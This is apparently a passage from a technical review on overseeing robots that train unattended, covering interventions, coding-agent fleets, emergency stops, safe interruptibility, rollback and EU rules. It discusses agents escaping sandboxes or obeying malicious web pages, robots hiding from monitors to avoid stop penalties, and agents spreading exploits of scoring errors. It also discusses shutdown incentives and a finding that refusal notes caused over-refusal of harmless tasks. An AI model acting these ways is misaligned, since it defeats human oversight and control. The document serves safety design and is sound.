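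The content of the notes therefore seems to be responsible. Zhao and colleagues explain that notes from successful tasks describe how to act but not when to stop. A note about lighting a candle, for example, is harmless until the next instruction involves something that shouldn't burn. In 18% to 39% of the household cases they examined, however, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its answers correctly. Those agents had been safer before partly because they were less competent.

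Adding notes about refusing harmful tasks reduced the decline, but the agents then refused more harmless tasks as well.

The result applies most directly to robots that plan with a language model and keep a memory of past tasks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) presents this design as a new direction for the field. The result could also apply to the VLM that picks tasks in a system like FIND, if that VLM saved notes between attempts.

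For robots whose weights change, the experiment is only a reason for caution. A similar decline is plausible, because a reward for finished tasks likewise gives the robot no credit for holding back, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test for one. They measured obedience to harmful instructions, which an arm practising eight fixed tasks never receives. Any decline would be harder to reverse in these robots, because a person can read and delete a stored note, but the effect of one attempt on a network is spread over millions of weights.

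A team can test for drift by giving the robot the same tests before training and after each long stretch of it. The tests should cover situations in which the robot should refuse or stop, such as a dummy hand lying in the workspace or an instruction to put a metal spoon in a microwave. If an instruction would be dangerous to carry out, the team can leave the motors off, since the planned movements are enough to score the response.

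### What occasional human checks can catch

Occasional human tests are good at finding large changes that last. Twenty attempts will almost certainly reveal that a skill's success rate has fallen from 70% to 10%. The same test will reveal a knocked camera or a gripper that no longer closes, if the fault affects a task in the test. When people also watch videos of successful attempts, they can find visible habits such as opening the wrong drawer or slamming drawers shut.

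Human tests are poor at detecting drops of 10 or 20 percentage points in one skill's success rate, unless the team spends hours on each test. Automatic counters are better because they use every attempt, although their scores need regular auditing. Human tests can also miss problems that come and go. If a test takes place every six hours, a problem that lasts two hours has about a one-in-three chance of overlapping with it. Detecting wear that the policy compensates for requires scripted movements and motor records, because the success rate may not change until the part breaks.

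None of these tests can rule out rare harm. If a robot completes 456 episodes without a harmful event, as many episodes as FIND ran in six hours, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 150 at 95% confidence, or one harmful event every two hours at 76 episodes an hour. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without a harmful event, which is more than two weeks of continuous practice. The policy would also have to stay the same throughout, but training changes it. For harm that would be unacceptable even once, a team therefore has to rely on physical limits that hold whatever the policy has learned.

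## Dividing supervision between people and software

The calls for help, audits and repeated tests described so far all take a person's time. A team can save some of that time with software supervisors, which are programs or AI models that do a job the person watching used to do. Researchers have tried three broad arrangements. In the first, a person watches and corrects the robot throughout training. In the second, software decides when to step in, and a person stays available as a backup. In the third, which is the most automated, people build the safeguards once and AI agents run everything after that.

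### A person watches and corrects throughout

HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, shows how well close supervision can work. An operator watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when the policy gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from. The robot learns from these corrections, 20 to 30 demonstrations, and its own attempts, which a small classifier scores. The tasks included pressing a memory card into its slot and using two arms to install a car dashboard. Nearly all of them took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, though threading a timing belt over pulleys took 6. Each policy then succeeded in all 100 of its test trials, while policies that only imitated people had an average success rate of 49.7%.

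Only some tasks needed the corrections. When the researchers replaced them with 200 demonstrations, the success rate was 48% on the memory card, zero on the dashboard and 100% for flipping an object in a pan. For whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, they considered live corrections impractical and relied on 30 recorded demonstrations. Some movements may therefore be impossible to correct in time, even with an operator present.

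The operator intervenes less as the policy improves. In the tasks for which the paper plots it, the share of each episode under human control fell to zero by the end of training. The average over a whole run is much higher. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 34.3% for HIL-SERL on five tasks of its own, and *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports 54.0% on a partly different set of five. These figures count only time at the controls and leave out the time the operator spends watching without intervening.

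Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, used corrections more selectively to improve a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Their robots practised in rounds, with training in between. For assembling cardboard boxes, each of the two rounds had 600 attempts without help and 360 with an expert's corrections. Boxes completed per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the original figure after the second. For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round had 300 attempts on four robots and no corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, and items folded per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds.

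These researchers didn't expect corrections to fix everything. They explain that taking over disrupts an attempt, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections do little for subtle qualities such as speed. They also say their system isn't fully autonomous, since people still scored attempts and reset scenes. But working in rounds helps oversight because, as *Physical AI* points out, a team that updates the policy between rounds can test each new version on the robot before collecting more data.

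The best argument for constant supervision is that a person can respond to a problem nobody listed in advance, such as a burning smell or a fraying cable. But constant supervision takes about one operator per robot, so ten robots practising for 16 hours each day require 20 eight-hour shifts.

### Software steps in and a person stands by

Most corrections don't prevent accidents. Deng and colleagues argue that the main cost of supervised training is slow, unproductive practice, so their system, UniIntervene, looks for attempts that have stopped making progress. A learned model estimates how close an attempt is to success, as a value V between 0 and 1. The risk at step t is

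Rₜ = (1 − Vₜ) Σ γⁱ (ε − ΔVₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 0 to K − 1

where ΔV is the change in V over one step, ε is the progress expected per step, and γ, a number below 1, gives older steps less weight. A second network learns to predict this risk. If the prediction is high enough, a recovery policy takes over and steers towards a promising state from an earlier intervention.

Because the sum covers K steps, a brief dip while the robot adjusts its grip doesn't set off a recovery. The factor (1 − V) lowers the risk near the end of the task, so a stall at V = 0.9 counts a seventh as much as one at V = 0.3. This avoids needless interruptions, but it also makes the trigger less sensitive to a connector that jams in its last millimetre, so a force limit has to deal with that case.

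UniIntervene cut the share of steps in which people controlled the robot from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised average success from 81% to 88%. When Deng and colleagues used Li and colleagues' failure prediction instead, human control fell to 24.6%, but success also fell, to 77%. Deng and colleagues attribute this to failures that barely change the camera image. When they removed the memory of promising states in a test on two tasks, the trigger remained just as accurate, but success fell from 95% to 85%. A team therefore has to test both whether the alarm is right and whether the robot recovers after it.

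AutoSERL, the system in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, uses simple geometry instead of a learned value. A person gives one demonstration and marks two points on its path. The program then follows these rules:

- A window slides along the demonstrated path as the attempt proceeds. If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, the program guides it there, unless that would mean going backwards.
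- If the robot is between the two marked points and has made almost no progress in 20 steps, the program moves it back to the first point and replays the demonstration up to the second.
- Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten interventions, the program stops intervening.

On six tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and opening a drawer with a hook, the policies succeeded in all 50 trials after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL took 6 to 70 minutes to reach the same result and was faster on only one task. The objects started in the same place every time, and people still scored the training attempts by hand.

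Such rules can also harm training. When the researchers removed the recovery step but kept the guidance, training went worse than with no guidance at all, because the guidance could lead the robot into positions close to failure. When the guidance never stopped, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined.

In UniIntervene++, Lin and colleagues let the type of help change as the policy improves. A scheduling network repeatedly chooses between three controllers. One is the policy that is still learning, another steers the gripper back to a demonstrated path, and the third is a task program that combines prepared movements using estimated object positions. The scheduler's reward for each choice is

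task reward − charge for using help − charge for the time taken

The system makes the policy work alone at regular intervals, because the scheduler could otherwise keep choosing the reliable helpers and never let the policy practise. These periods get longer when the policy does well. On one task, transferring a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate rose from zero to 88%. But the reward contains no penalty for damage, so nothing in it trains the scheduler to call for help just because a movement is dangerous.

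Lin and colleagues compared all four systems on the same five tasks, with 60 test trials per task.

| System | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL did much worse here than in its own paper. In one attempt at the ring task, the gripper closed without grasping the ring, and the program returned it to the demonstrated path. The robot then went through the rest of the transfer with the gripper empty.

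With UniIntervene++, software or a person was in control for 56% of training steps, so it didn't reach 0.8% by giving less help. When Lin and colleagues removed the task program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested. Some of the operator's work has therefore moved to an earlier stage, when somebody prepares the movements and a way to locate the objects.

The larger problem for staffing is that the 0.8% figure measures how much people controlled the robot, not how much attention they had to pay to it. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and people controlled the robot for 0.30% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. Lin and colleagues kept human takeover as a safety override, which they needed mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. Somebody has to notice an unsafe state to use the override, so the experiment doesn't show that the operator can leave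 the room, even though it shows that the operator has far less to do.

### People build the safeguards and agents run the training

*ENPIRE*, published in June 2026 by researchers at NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and UC Berkeley, removes the operator from the training loop. Its fleet has eight identical stations, each with two six-jointed arms, three or four cameras, a computer and its own coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs.

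In the first of two stages, the agents write programs that keep the robot within limits, score its attempts and reset the scene, and people assess the results. The finished programs become interfaces that the agents can use but not change. In the second stage, the agents try to raise the success rate on their own. They run attempts, study the logs and videos, read research papers and rewrite the training code. They exchange code through Git, a version-control system, and can copy what has worked at another station.

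Several safeguards take the place of the person watching:

- **Hard limits** restrict where and how the arms can move, and breaking one ends the attempt.
- **Force-limited grippers** close with bounded force, so that a bad contact should end in a harmless stall. *ENPIRE* calls this essential because nobody is there to intervene.
- **A held-out test** checks the scoring program against labelled examples. A person supplies a few minutes of successes and failures and sets the required precision, recall and speed. The agent may study its mistakes on the test examples, but it can't train on them or change how the test calculates the result.

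The strongest case for this design is that people make the important decisions in advance, when they are alert and can test them, and that one set of safeguards serves every station. A written force limit also works equally well at any hour.

Each safeguard has a gap. The grippers have a force limit, but the arm joints follow commanded positions, so limiting the grip doesn't directly limit how hard a closed gripper presses on a table. The held-out test becomes less independent each time an agent studies the failures and tries again, so a team should keep a second set of examples that no agent sees.

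The agents' permissions deserve the closest review. Each agent works in a sandbox that confines it to one code repository, where it runs commands without a person approving each step and has unrestricted internet access. The same computer runs the agent and the server that passes its commands to the robot. If an agent escapes the sandbox or follows malicious instructions on a web page, the limits will hold only if it can't reach them. *ENPIRE* lists only idle robots and the cost of running the language models as limitations, so it doesn't settle whether an agent could reach the limits. A team copying the design could put the limits in a separate motor controller, allow only a short list of websites, and require a person's approval for any change outside the training code.

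The headline result is a 99% success rate on tasks such as putting pins into a pin box and cutting a zip tie. This counts up to eight tries within one rollout. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44% of the time would be enough, since

1 − (1 − 0.44)⁸ ≈ 0.99

The robot can respond to what went wrong, so its tries aren't independent and the single-try success rate can't be calculated from the 99% figure. *ENPIRE* defends the measure by arguing that recovering from mistakes is part of being reliable. That is reasonable for judging usefulness, but a reviewer judging wear and damage also needs the number of failed tries, because each one is another physical contact.

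Adding stations sped up learning but increased total robot time. With eight stations instead of one, the time to master pushing a T-shaped block into place fell from about five hours to two, while the total across all stations rose from about five hours to 16. For the pins, learning time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, while total robot time rose to more than five hours. The fleet therefore had roughly three times as much opportunity to break something while learning the same skill.

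All three coding agents tested solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot. The paper's acknowledgements list five people who operated the fleet, so "unattended" refers only to the training loop.

*PyRUA-REAL* (2026) also has coding agents learn from physical practice, and stores the results as memory and executable skills. The finished programs run without calling an agent at every step. This could make review easier, because a person can read and test a fixed program before the robot uses it unattended.

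### When software supervisors make the same mistake

Several software supervisors offer little extra protection if they all fail in the same situations. Suppose one VLM picks the tasks, scores the attempts and writes the morning report, but mistakes the upper drawer of a cabinet for the middle one. It assigns the robot the task of opening the middle drawer, scores an open upper drawer as a success, and reports that the robot has learned to open the middle drawer. The task list, the scores and the report agree because they contain the same error.

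The effect is easy to calculate for two checkers that each miss a share p of failures. The share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. If each misses 5% and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.25% of failures, or one in 400. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 2.6%, about ten times as many. With a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing.

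The systems in this section contain several such links. In UniIntervene, the same value model estimates progress for the trigger and selects the states the robot should return to. If it overrates states in which the gripper holds the wrong object, the trigger may not fire, and those states may also enter the memory as recovery targets. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated value can make the system intervene too early or too late.

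*ENPIRE*'s eight stations all run the same scoring program, and their agents copy each other's methods. A method that exploits a scoring error at one station can therefore spread to the other seven, and eight high scores would then be no better evidence than one. FIND also relies on one VLM for two jobs, so its human-scored tests matter.

Adding a different kind of evidence reduces scoring errors more than having a second model judge the same image. *ENPIRE*'s program for scoring pin insertion combines the camera's view of the pin with the insertion depth, calculated from the arm's position, and the force at the gripper. A reflection that misleads the camera doesn't affect the depth or force measurements. For the zip tie, the program uses two camera views because a single one could produce false positives. Adding a second VLM from another company may help less than either method, since both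 models would receive the same misleading image and may have learned from similar data.

Before relying on two checkers, a team can measure how often both miss the same failure. Suppose people label 100 failed attempts, and each checker misses eight of them. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have fewer than one miss in common on average. If they share five, the second checker catches only three of the eight failures that the first one misses.

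The program that picks the tasks should not be the only one that scores them, and neither it nor a scoring program should write the only report. Some of the report, such as the number of attempts, stops, motor overloads and calls for help, can come directly from the logs. The videos for human review should be a random sample, because a model that chooses them could leave out the attempts it has misinterpreted.

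### Which robot gets help first

Once robots can call for help, one person can look after several of them. Two algorithms address how to share that person's attention.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) addresses when a robot should call for human help. The team first decides how much help to provide. The robot calls when a situation is unfamiliar or risky. It treats a situation as unfamiliar when several versions of its policy disagree, and as risky when a critic estimates a low chance of finishing the task. The program sets both thresholds from the data to keep the amount of help near the level the team chose. In a study, ten people each looked after three simulated robots while playing a memory game. Compared with the next best method, the people did 58% better at the game and the robots did 80% better at their task.

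A budget protects the person's time, but it doesn't reduce the number of problems. If twice as many things go wrong one night, keeping to the budget leaves some of them unanswered. A dangerous event should therefore stop the robot and alert a person even if no budget is left.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that decides which robots people should help first. It ranks the robots by priority and sends the available people to those at the top. Robots that have violated a constraint come first, followed by those in unfamiliar situations and then those likely to fail. The researchers measured the return on human effort, or the reward the fleet earns relative to the human help it uses. In simulations with 100 robots, the program achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The researchers also ran a physical test in which two remote operators supported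 four arms that pushed blocks.

### How many robots one person can supervise

FIND's robot needed help about five times an hour. Assuming each call takes two minutes, including the time to walk over, one robot takes up ten minutes of a person's hour, and six robots take up all of it. A person sitting beside the arm, as in Telrandhe and Sharma's test, needs only seconds per call.

Calls arrive at irregular times, so robots have to wait long before the person is fully occupied. For random calls of varying length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before help begins:

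wait = s × b / (1 − b)

If calls last s minutes on average and take up a share b of the person's time, the wait is s × b / (1 − b) minutes. With four robots, s is 2 and b is 4/6, so the wait is 2 × 0.667 / 0.333 = 4 minutes.

The formula assumes that calls keep arriving at the same rate even when robots are waiting. That is appropriate if a robot can continue with another task while it waits. If it stops instead, it makes no new calls until someone has helped it, so the waits are shorter. The last column shows the waits when robots stop.

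| Robots | Person's time taken up by calls | Average wait if robots keep working | Calls that wait over ten minutes | Average wait if robots stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 minutes | 4% | 0.6 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 4 minutes | 13% | 1.1 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 10 minutes | 36% | 1.6 minutes |
| 6 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing | 2.3 minutes |

If robots sharing one supervisor keep working while they wait for help, going from four robots to five more than doubles the wait. If they stop while they wait, the waits look tolerable, but each robot in a group of five practises only 77% of the time, compared with 86% if it has a supervisor to itself.

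Three or four robots per person is therefore a sensible limit at this rate of calls. Even that leaves little time for audits and inspections, and one fault can produce several calls at once. If the lights go out and four robots stop, the last one waits six minutes. Halving either the number of calls or the time per call would double the number of robots one person could handle. At one call per robot per hour, as in the MEDAL++ experiments, 30 robots would fill the person's time, and a sensible limit would be 15 to 20.

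*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes an experiment with a much larger fleet of 96 robots. A fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. Faults took up 1.3% of robot time, so slightly more than one robot was out of action on average. The software restarted failed robot programs while the other robots carried on. One or two people could probably have handled all the faults, even if each needed attention for as long as it lasted.

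Scoring and resetting take far more work than handling faults. Assume also that an attempt lasts two minutes and that a person then takes 20 seconds to mark the result and restore the scene. Each robot would need a person for one seventh of the time, so 96 robots would need at least 14 people working without a break. In such a fleet, a reliable success evaluator and an automatic reset would save much more labour than better fault handling.

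### Staying alert when little happens

The staffing calculation assumes that the robot will call a person whenever it needs help. If the person must also notice problems that the software misses, the limit depends on the person's attention, and people are poor at watching for rare events.

In a 1948 study prompted by wartime radar watches, Norman Mackworth found that people miss more signals after the first half hour of watching. They watched a clock hand for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

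Watching a robot is different from either test, so these percentages may not carry over. But someone supervising UniIntervene++ is in a similar position, having to act for only 24 seconds in more than two hours. As the software improves, the person will need to intervene less often and is likely to miss a larger share of the moments that require it. The AutoSERL paper gives operator fatigue as a reason to automate interventions, but its experiments don't measure fatigue. Watching a partly automated system for rare failures may be more tiring than supervising one that needs frequent corrections.

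An audible alarm avoids part of the problem because the person no longer has to watch the screen. It works only if most alarms are worth answering, because people soon ignore one that is usually wrong.

If a plan relies on someone watching, the team should measure how well that person detects faults. Airport security services test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into their X-ray pictures. A robotics team could stage harmless faults, for example by leaving an object where it doesn't belong or replaying a video of a failed attempt. Twenty staged faults would give only a rough detection rate, just as 20 attempts give only a rough success rate. Limiting shifts to about half an hour would also help, since detection declined after that long in Mackworth's study.

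The arrangement can change as training proceeds. Constant supervision is worthwhile at the start, when the policy is erratic and nobody knows how the robot fails, and on many tasks this stage takes only a few hours. Once nearly all logged interventions concern stuck objects and failed grasps, one person can answer calls from three or four robots. Before leaving the robots unattended, the team should check every remaining kind of intervention in the log and identify the safeguard that would have handled it. A robot isn't ready to run alone if any dangerous event would have been caught only by an operator.

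## Stopping the robot, undoing its updates and meeting legal duties

When a person or program notices a problem during an unattended run, the next step is to stop the robot, and the team may then have to undo what it has learned since the problem began. A robot can also learn from being stopped, so how the team stops it affects later training. European law sets rules on both stopping and continued learning, and most of them start to apply between January 2027 and August 2028.

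### Emergency stops, pauses and takeovers

A hardware emergency stop halts the robot through a circuit that bypasses the computer running the policy. It either cuts motor power immediately or brakes the arm and then cuts power. Pausing learning stops only the updates, so the robot may keep moving under the last policy it received. In a takeover, a person steers the robot while the motors stay powered, as HIL-SERL's operators did with a 3D mouse.

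| Method | Network fails | Camera fails | Supervising software fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired emergency button | Works | Works | Works |
| Gate switch wired to the motor controller | Works | Works | Works |
| Stop command from a phone or control room | Fails | Works, if something else reveals the problem | Fails if the command passes through that software |
| Pause in learning | Fails if the training program runs elsewhere | Works | May fail |
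| Takeover beside the robot | Works if the controls are local | Works, because the person can see the arm | Works only if the controls use a separate program |
| Takeover from another place | Fails | Fails, unless there is a second camera | Works only if the controls use a separate program |

The emergency button is the most reliable of these, but it works only if someone is there to press it. An unattended robot therefore also needs a watchdog, a timer in the motor controller that stops the arm if a regular signal from the supervising software fails to arrive. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² travels 7.5 cm after the last signal if the timer allows 0.1 seconds, and just over a metre if it allows two seconds. The software can keep sending the signal even when the camera image is frozen, so it should send each signal only after checking a new camera frame.

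*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* proposes a monitor that runs outside the main AI model and can stop the robot under fixed rules without waiting for the model to respond. The paper also warns that after cancelling a movement, the system has to confirm that the robot has stopped and is holding a suitable position before it sends a conflicting command. It can use the joint encoders to check this even when the camera has failed.

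Cutting the power can cause harm. An arm with brakes holds its pose, but a walking robot falls over, and some grippers drop whatever they are holding. Before the first unattended run, the team should test the emergency stop in several poses and with a load. It should also check any software that automatically restarts failed programs, as the 96-robot fleet's software did. After an emergency stop, the robot should stay still until a person has looked at the scene and ordered a restart.

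### How stops can bias learning

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. These interruptions lower the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to prefer the outdoor work.

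Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour and not as part of the task. If π is the robot's policy and π_INT the behaviour during a stop, the robot actually follows

π_actual(a|s) = θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s)

Here I(s) is the probability that situation s calls for a stop, and θ is the probability that the stop then takes effect. A learning algorithm is safely interruptible if, despite repeated stops, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever stop it again. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents this as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that accept correction.

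Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it estimates future reward. SARSA, an on-policy method, updates its estimate towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next, even if a safety program forced it. Q-learning, an off-policy method, updates towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the robot takes it.

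Suppose a robot arm at the centre of a bench can pick either a near part or a far part. Picking the near part earns a reward of 0.9 and leaves the arm at the centre. Picking the far part earns 1 and leaves the arm at the boundary of its work area, where it could pick another part worth 1 on its way back. But a safety program always stops the arm at the boundary and returns it to the centre with no reward. The rewards and the discount factor (γ = 0.5) come from a two-state example by Orseau and Armstrong.

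| Method | Value of the near part | Value of the far part | What the arm learns to pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARSA | 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 1.80 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45 | The near part |
| Q-learning, in the limit | 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.90 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.00 | The far part |

SARSA values the boundary at 0.9, because the forced return brings no reward and leads to a centre worth 1.8. Q-learning values it at 2, because it calculates the value as if the arm could pick the second part. As a result, only SARSA learns to avoid the boundary.

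Q-learning can reach this result only if the arm sometimes picks that second part. If the safety program stops every attempt from the first day, and the estimate for the untried action starts at zero, Q-learning also values the far part at 1.45 and avoids the boundary. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ rise gradually to 1. One schedule in their proof, with its constant set to 1, is θ = 1 − 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. At the 100th visit, one stop in ten would still fail, and if the program tried to stop the arm on each of the first 10,000 visits, about 200 stops would fail.

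That may be acceptable in simulation, but a stop that protects a person has to work every time. A team should keep such a stop fixed and accept that the robot may undervalue whatever lies beyond the stopping boundary. If that boundary marks a real hazard, it is good for the robot to learn to avoid it anyway. Safe interruptibility matters more for stops unrelated to the task, such as when a technician pauses the arm whenever it works near the door. With SARSA, the robot could learn from those pauses to neglect that end of the bench.

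Orseau and Armstrong also fix SARSA by drawing a′ from the robot's own policy instead of using the forced action. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm in R3L, already does this. The bias can still return if the log records each boundary stop as the end of an episode. The update then leaves out all future reward, so the far part is worth only 1 and even a robot using Q-learning learns to avoid it. The log should not mark the episode as finished when a stop is unrelated to the task.

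The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite number of states that the robot can visit again and again, which a camera-guided arm doesn't have. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether their approach extends to methods that adjust a policy directly. Scheduled stops are another open problem. If a technician stops the robot at 2 a.m. every night, it should ideally put down what it is holding beforehand, but it can't learn to do this if it ignores future stops.

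### When interventions are supposed to teach

HIL-SERL and the fleet systems store human interventions as training data so that the robot learns from being corrected. The robot can learn the wrong lesson from an intervention, but making it ignore interventions would defeat that purpose.

The robot may come to rely on an operator to rescue it. Suppose it succeeds in 20% of attempts after an awkward grasp, but an operator who takes over succeeds in 90%. If the log counts rescued attempts as ordinary successes, an on-policy method will value the awkward grasp at about 0.9, so training will do little to discourage it. The success rate will then drop when the operator leaves. An off-policy critic reduces this error, but only if it can estimate what the robot would have done alone. The team should therefore mark assisted successes in the log and test the robot without help.

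Penalizing the robot for being stopped creates a different risk. The robot can avoid the penalty by avoiding the hazard, or by moving so that the monitor can't see it, for example by putting the gripper between the object and the camera. Fewer stops are a sign of safer behavior only if an independent measure, such as motor load or damage found at inspection, also improves.

The log should therefore include the reason for each intervention:

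| Reason | What to store |
|---|---|
| Danger | The actions that led to it, with a penalty once a person has confirmed the danger |
| Correction | The operator's movements, with the result marked as assisted |
| Maintenance, a visitor or the end of a shift | The attempt up to the stop, with no penalty and no end-of-episode mark |

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted attempts can also bias learning. For instance, if people usually stop the arm just before it drops something, the risky grasps left in the data will mostly be those that happened to hold.

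### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot has a planned action whose value to the person, u, it doesn't know. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. A person who always judges correctly allows the action if u is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth

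E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is never worse than acting at once or switching off. For example, if the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20, acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 8. If the person judges correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 12q − 4 on average, so it beats acting at once only when q is above two thirds.

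The main objection is that this incentive depends on the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, and it can be wrongly certain if its designers gave it a poor model of what people want. Carey (2018) developed this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*.

Neither model closely matches the robots that now practise alone. The off-switch game hardly applies to a policy that turns camera images into arm movements, because such a policy has no estimate of what people want. The game could become more relevant to robots that use a foundation model to interpret instructions and plan. The analysis by Orseau and Armstrong is a closer match, because any system that learns from reward can become biased by being stopped.

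For now, a more direct protection is to keep the stop switch out of the system's reach. The button should be outside the arm's workspace, and the policy's software should be unable to override the stop circuit. A coding agent that can rewrite training programs, as in *ENPIRE*, must also have no access to the stop or its settings.

### Saving versions and testing updates

To undo an update, a team needs a copy of the whole earlier system, not only the policy's weights. The checkpoint should also include the critic, the training program's internal state, the code version, the camera calibration, the success evaluator with its exact instructions, and a list of the attempts in the replay buffer. If an outside company hosts the VLM, the team should check how long the current version will remain available, because it can't fully roll back without the old evaluator.

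Updates are easier to undo if the large policy never changes. The robot can combine it with a small learned correction, as FIND does:

a = a_base(s) + clip(δ(s), −Δ, Δ)

Here a_base is the action of the frozen policy, δ the learned correction and Δ its limit. Setting δ to zero restores the original policy exactly. Nguyen and colleagues report a trend towards small, reversible modules like this one. Δ limits the correction at each step but not the total over the whole path. If the actions are relative movements, corrections of 5 mm at ten steps a second could add up to half a metre in ten seconds, so the robot still needs its workspace bounds.

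A new version should then pass an update gate before it replaces the one in use:

1. Run the old and new policies on the same stored observations and have a person look at the cases where their actions differ most. This takes minutes and can't break anything.
2. Test each skill the robot must keep, from fixed starting states, and compare the results with the same early checkpoint each time.
3. Test safety behaviour separately. The robot should stop on command in the middle of every skill, stay within its force limits, call for help when it should, and hold still when a dummy hand is in the way.
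4. Reject the version if it fails any safety test, however much its success rate has improved.

The second step takes the longest. Suppose each of eight skills normally succeeds 90% of the time, and the gate requires at least 16 successes in 20 attempts on each. A new version that is just as good will fail at least one of the eight tests about 30% of the time, while a skill that has fallen to 70% has a 24% chance of passing its test. With 60 attempts per skill and a pass mark of 49, the chance of failing an equally good version drops to 11%, and the chance of passing the weakened skill drops to 3%. But testing all eight skills then takes 480 attempts, or more than six hours at FIND's pace.

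A full gate is therefore practical for a daily or weekly release, but not for every training update. While a robot is training, it has to run untested versions of its policy, so safety depends on the fence and the limits on force and speed. The gate protects people around the other robots that later receive the policy.

### Staged release and rollback

A fault that occurs once in 500 episodes will often get through the gate. If a team released a version with that fault to 96 robots at once, each completing 76 episodes an hour, the fault would occur about 15 times in the first hour. On one robot, it would occur about once every six and a half hours.

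The first stage can therefore be a single robot with someone nearby. Running 1,500 episodes, which takes about 20 hours, gives a 95% chance of seeing this fault at least once. The next stage might be ten robots in varied settings, because a single site may not have the lighting or objects that cause a problem. Some robots should keep the old version throughout for comparison.

The team should decide before the release what will trigger a rollback and who can order one. Any unexpected contact with a person should be enough. The rollback itself has several steps:

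1. Stop the affected robots and confirm from the joint encoders that they are still.
2. Inspect the robots and their surroundings.
3. Restore the last accepted checkpoint, including its evaluator and settings.
4. Set aside all the data collected since that checkpoint.
5. Repeat the safety tests and a short test of each skill.
6. Have a person restart the robots, beginning with one.

It is worth rehearsing how to restore the old version of a robot's software, because a missing file or incompatible program is much easier to fix before an emergency. Each robot should also keep a copy of that version so that the team can restore it when the network is down.

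Restoring the software doesn't fix a broken cup or a strained gear, or heal an injury. It may not restore the old performance either. If the gripper has worn down since the checkpoint, the restored policy, which was trained before the wear, may do worse than the one it replaces. Someone has to repair or recalibrate the robot first.

Contaminated data can bring the fault back after the team restores an earlier policy. Suppose a faulty evaluator scored 456 of the 2,000 episodes in the replay buffer. If the team restores the policy but keeps the buffer, nearly a quarter of the training data has unreliable scores, and the restored policy may learn the same mistake. Each entry should record the time, the robot, the policy version and the evaluator version, so that the team can find the affected episodes and remove or rescore them. The team also has to trace copies of the data, because other robots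 may have trained on it and a planning system may have saved notes from it.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force. The new regulation has specific requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy:

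- The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
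- Software that performs a safety function must allow the recording of data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to keep for one year.

A separate rule requires a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload.

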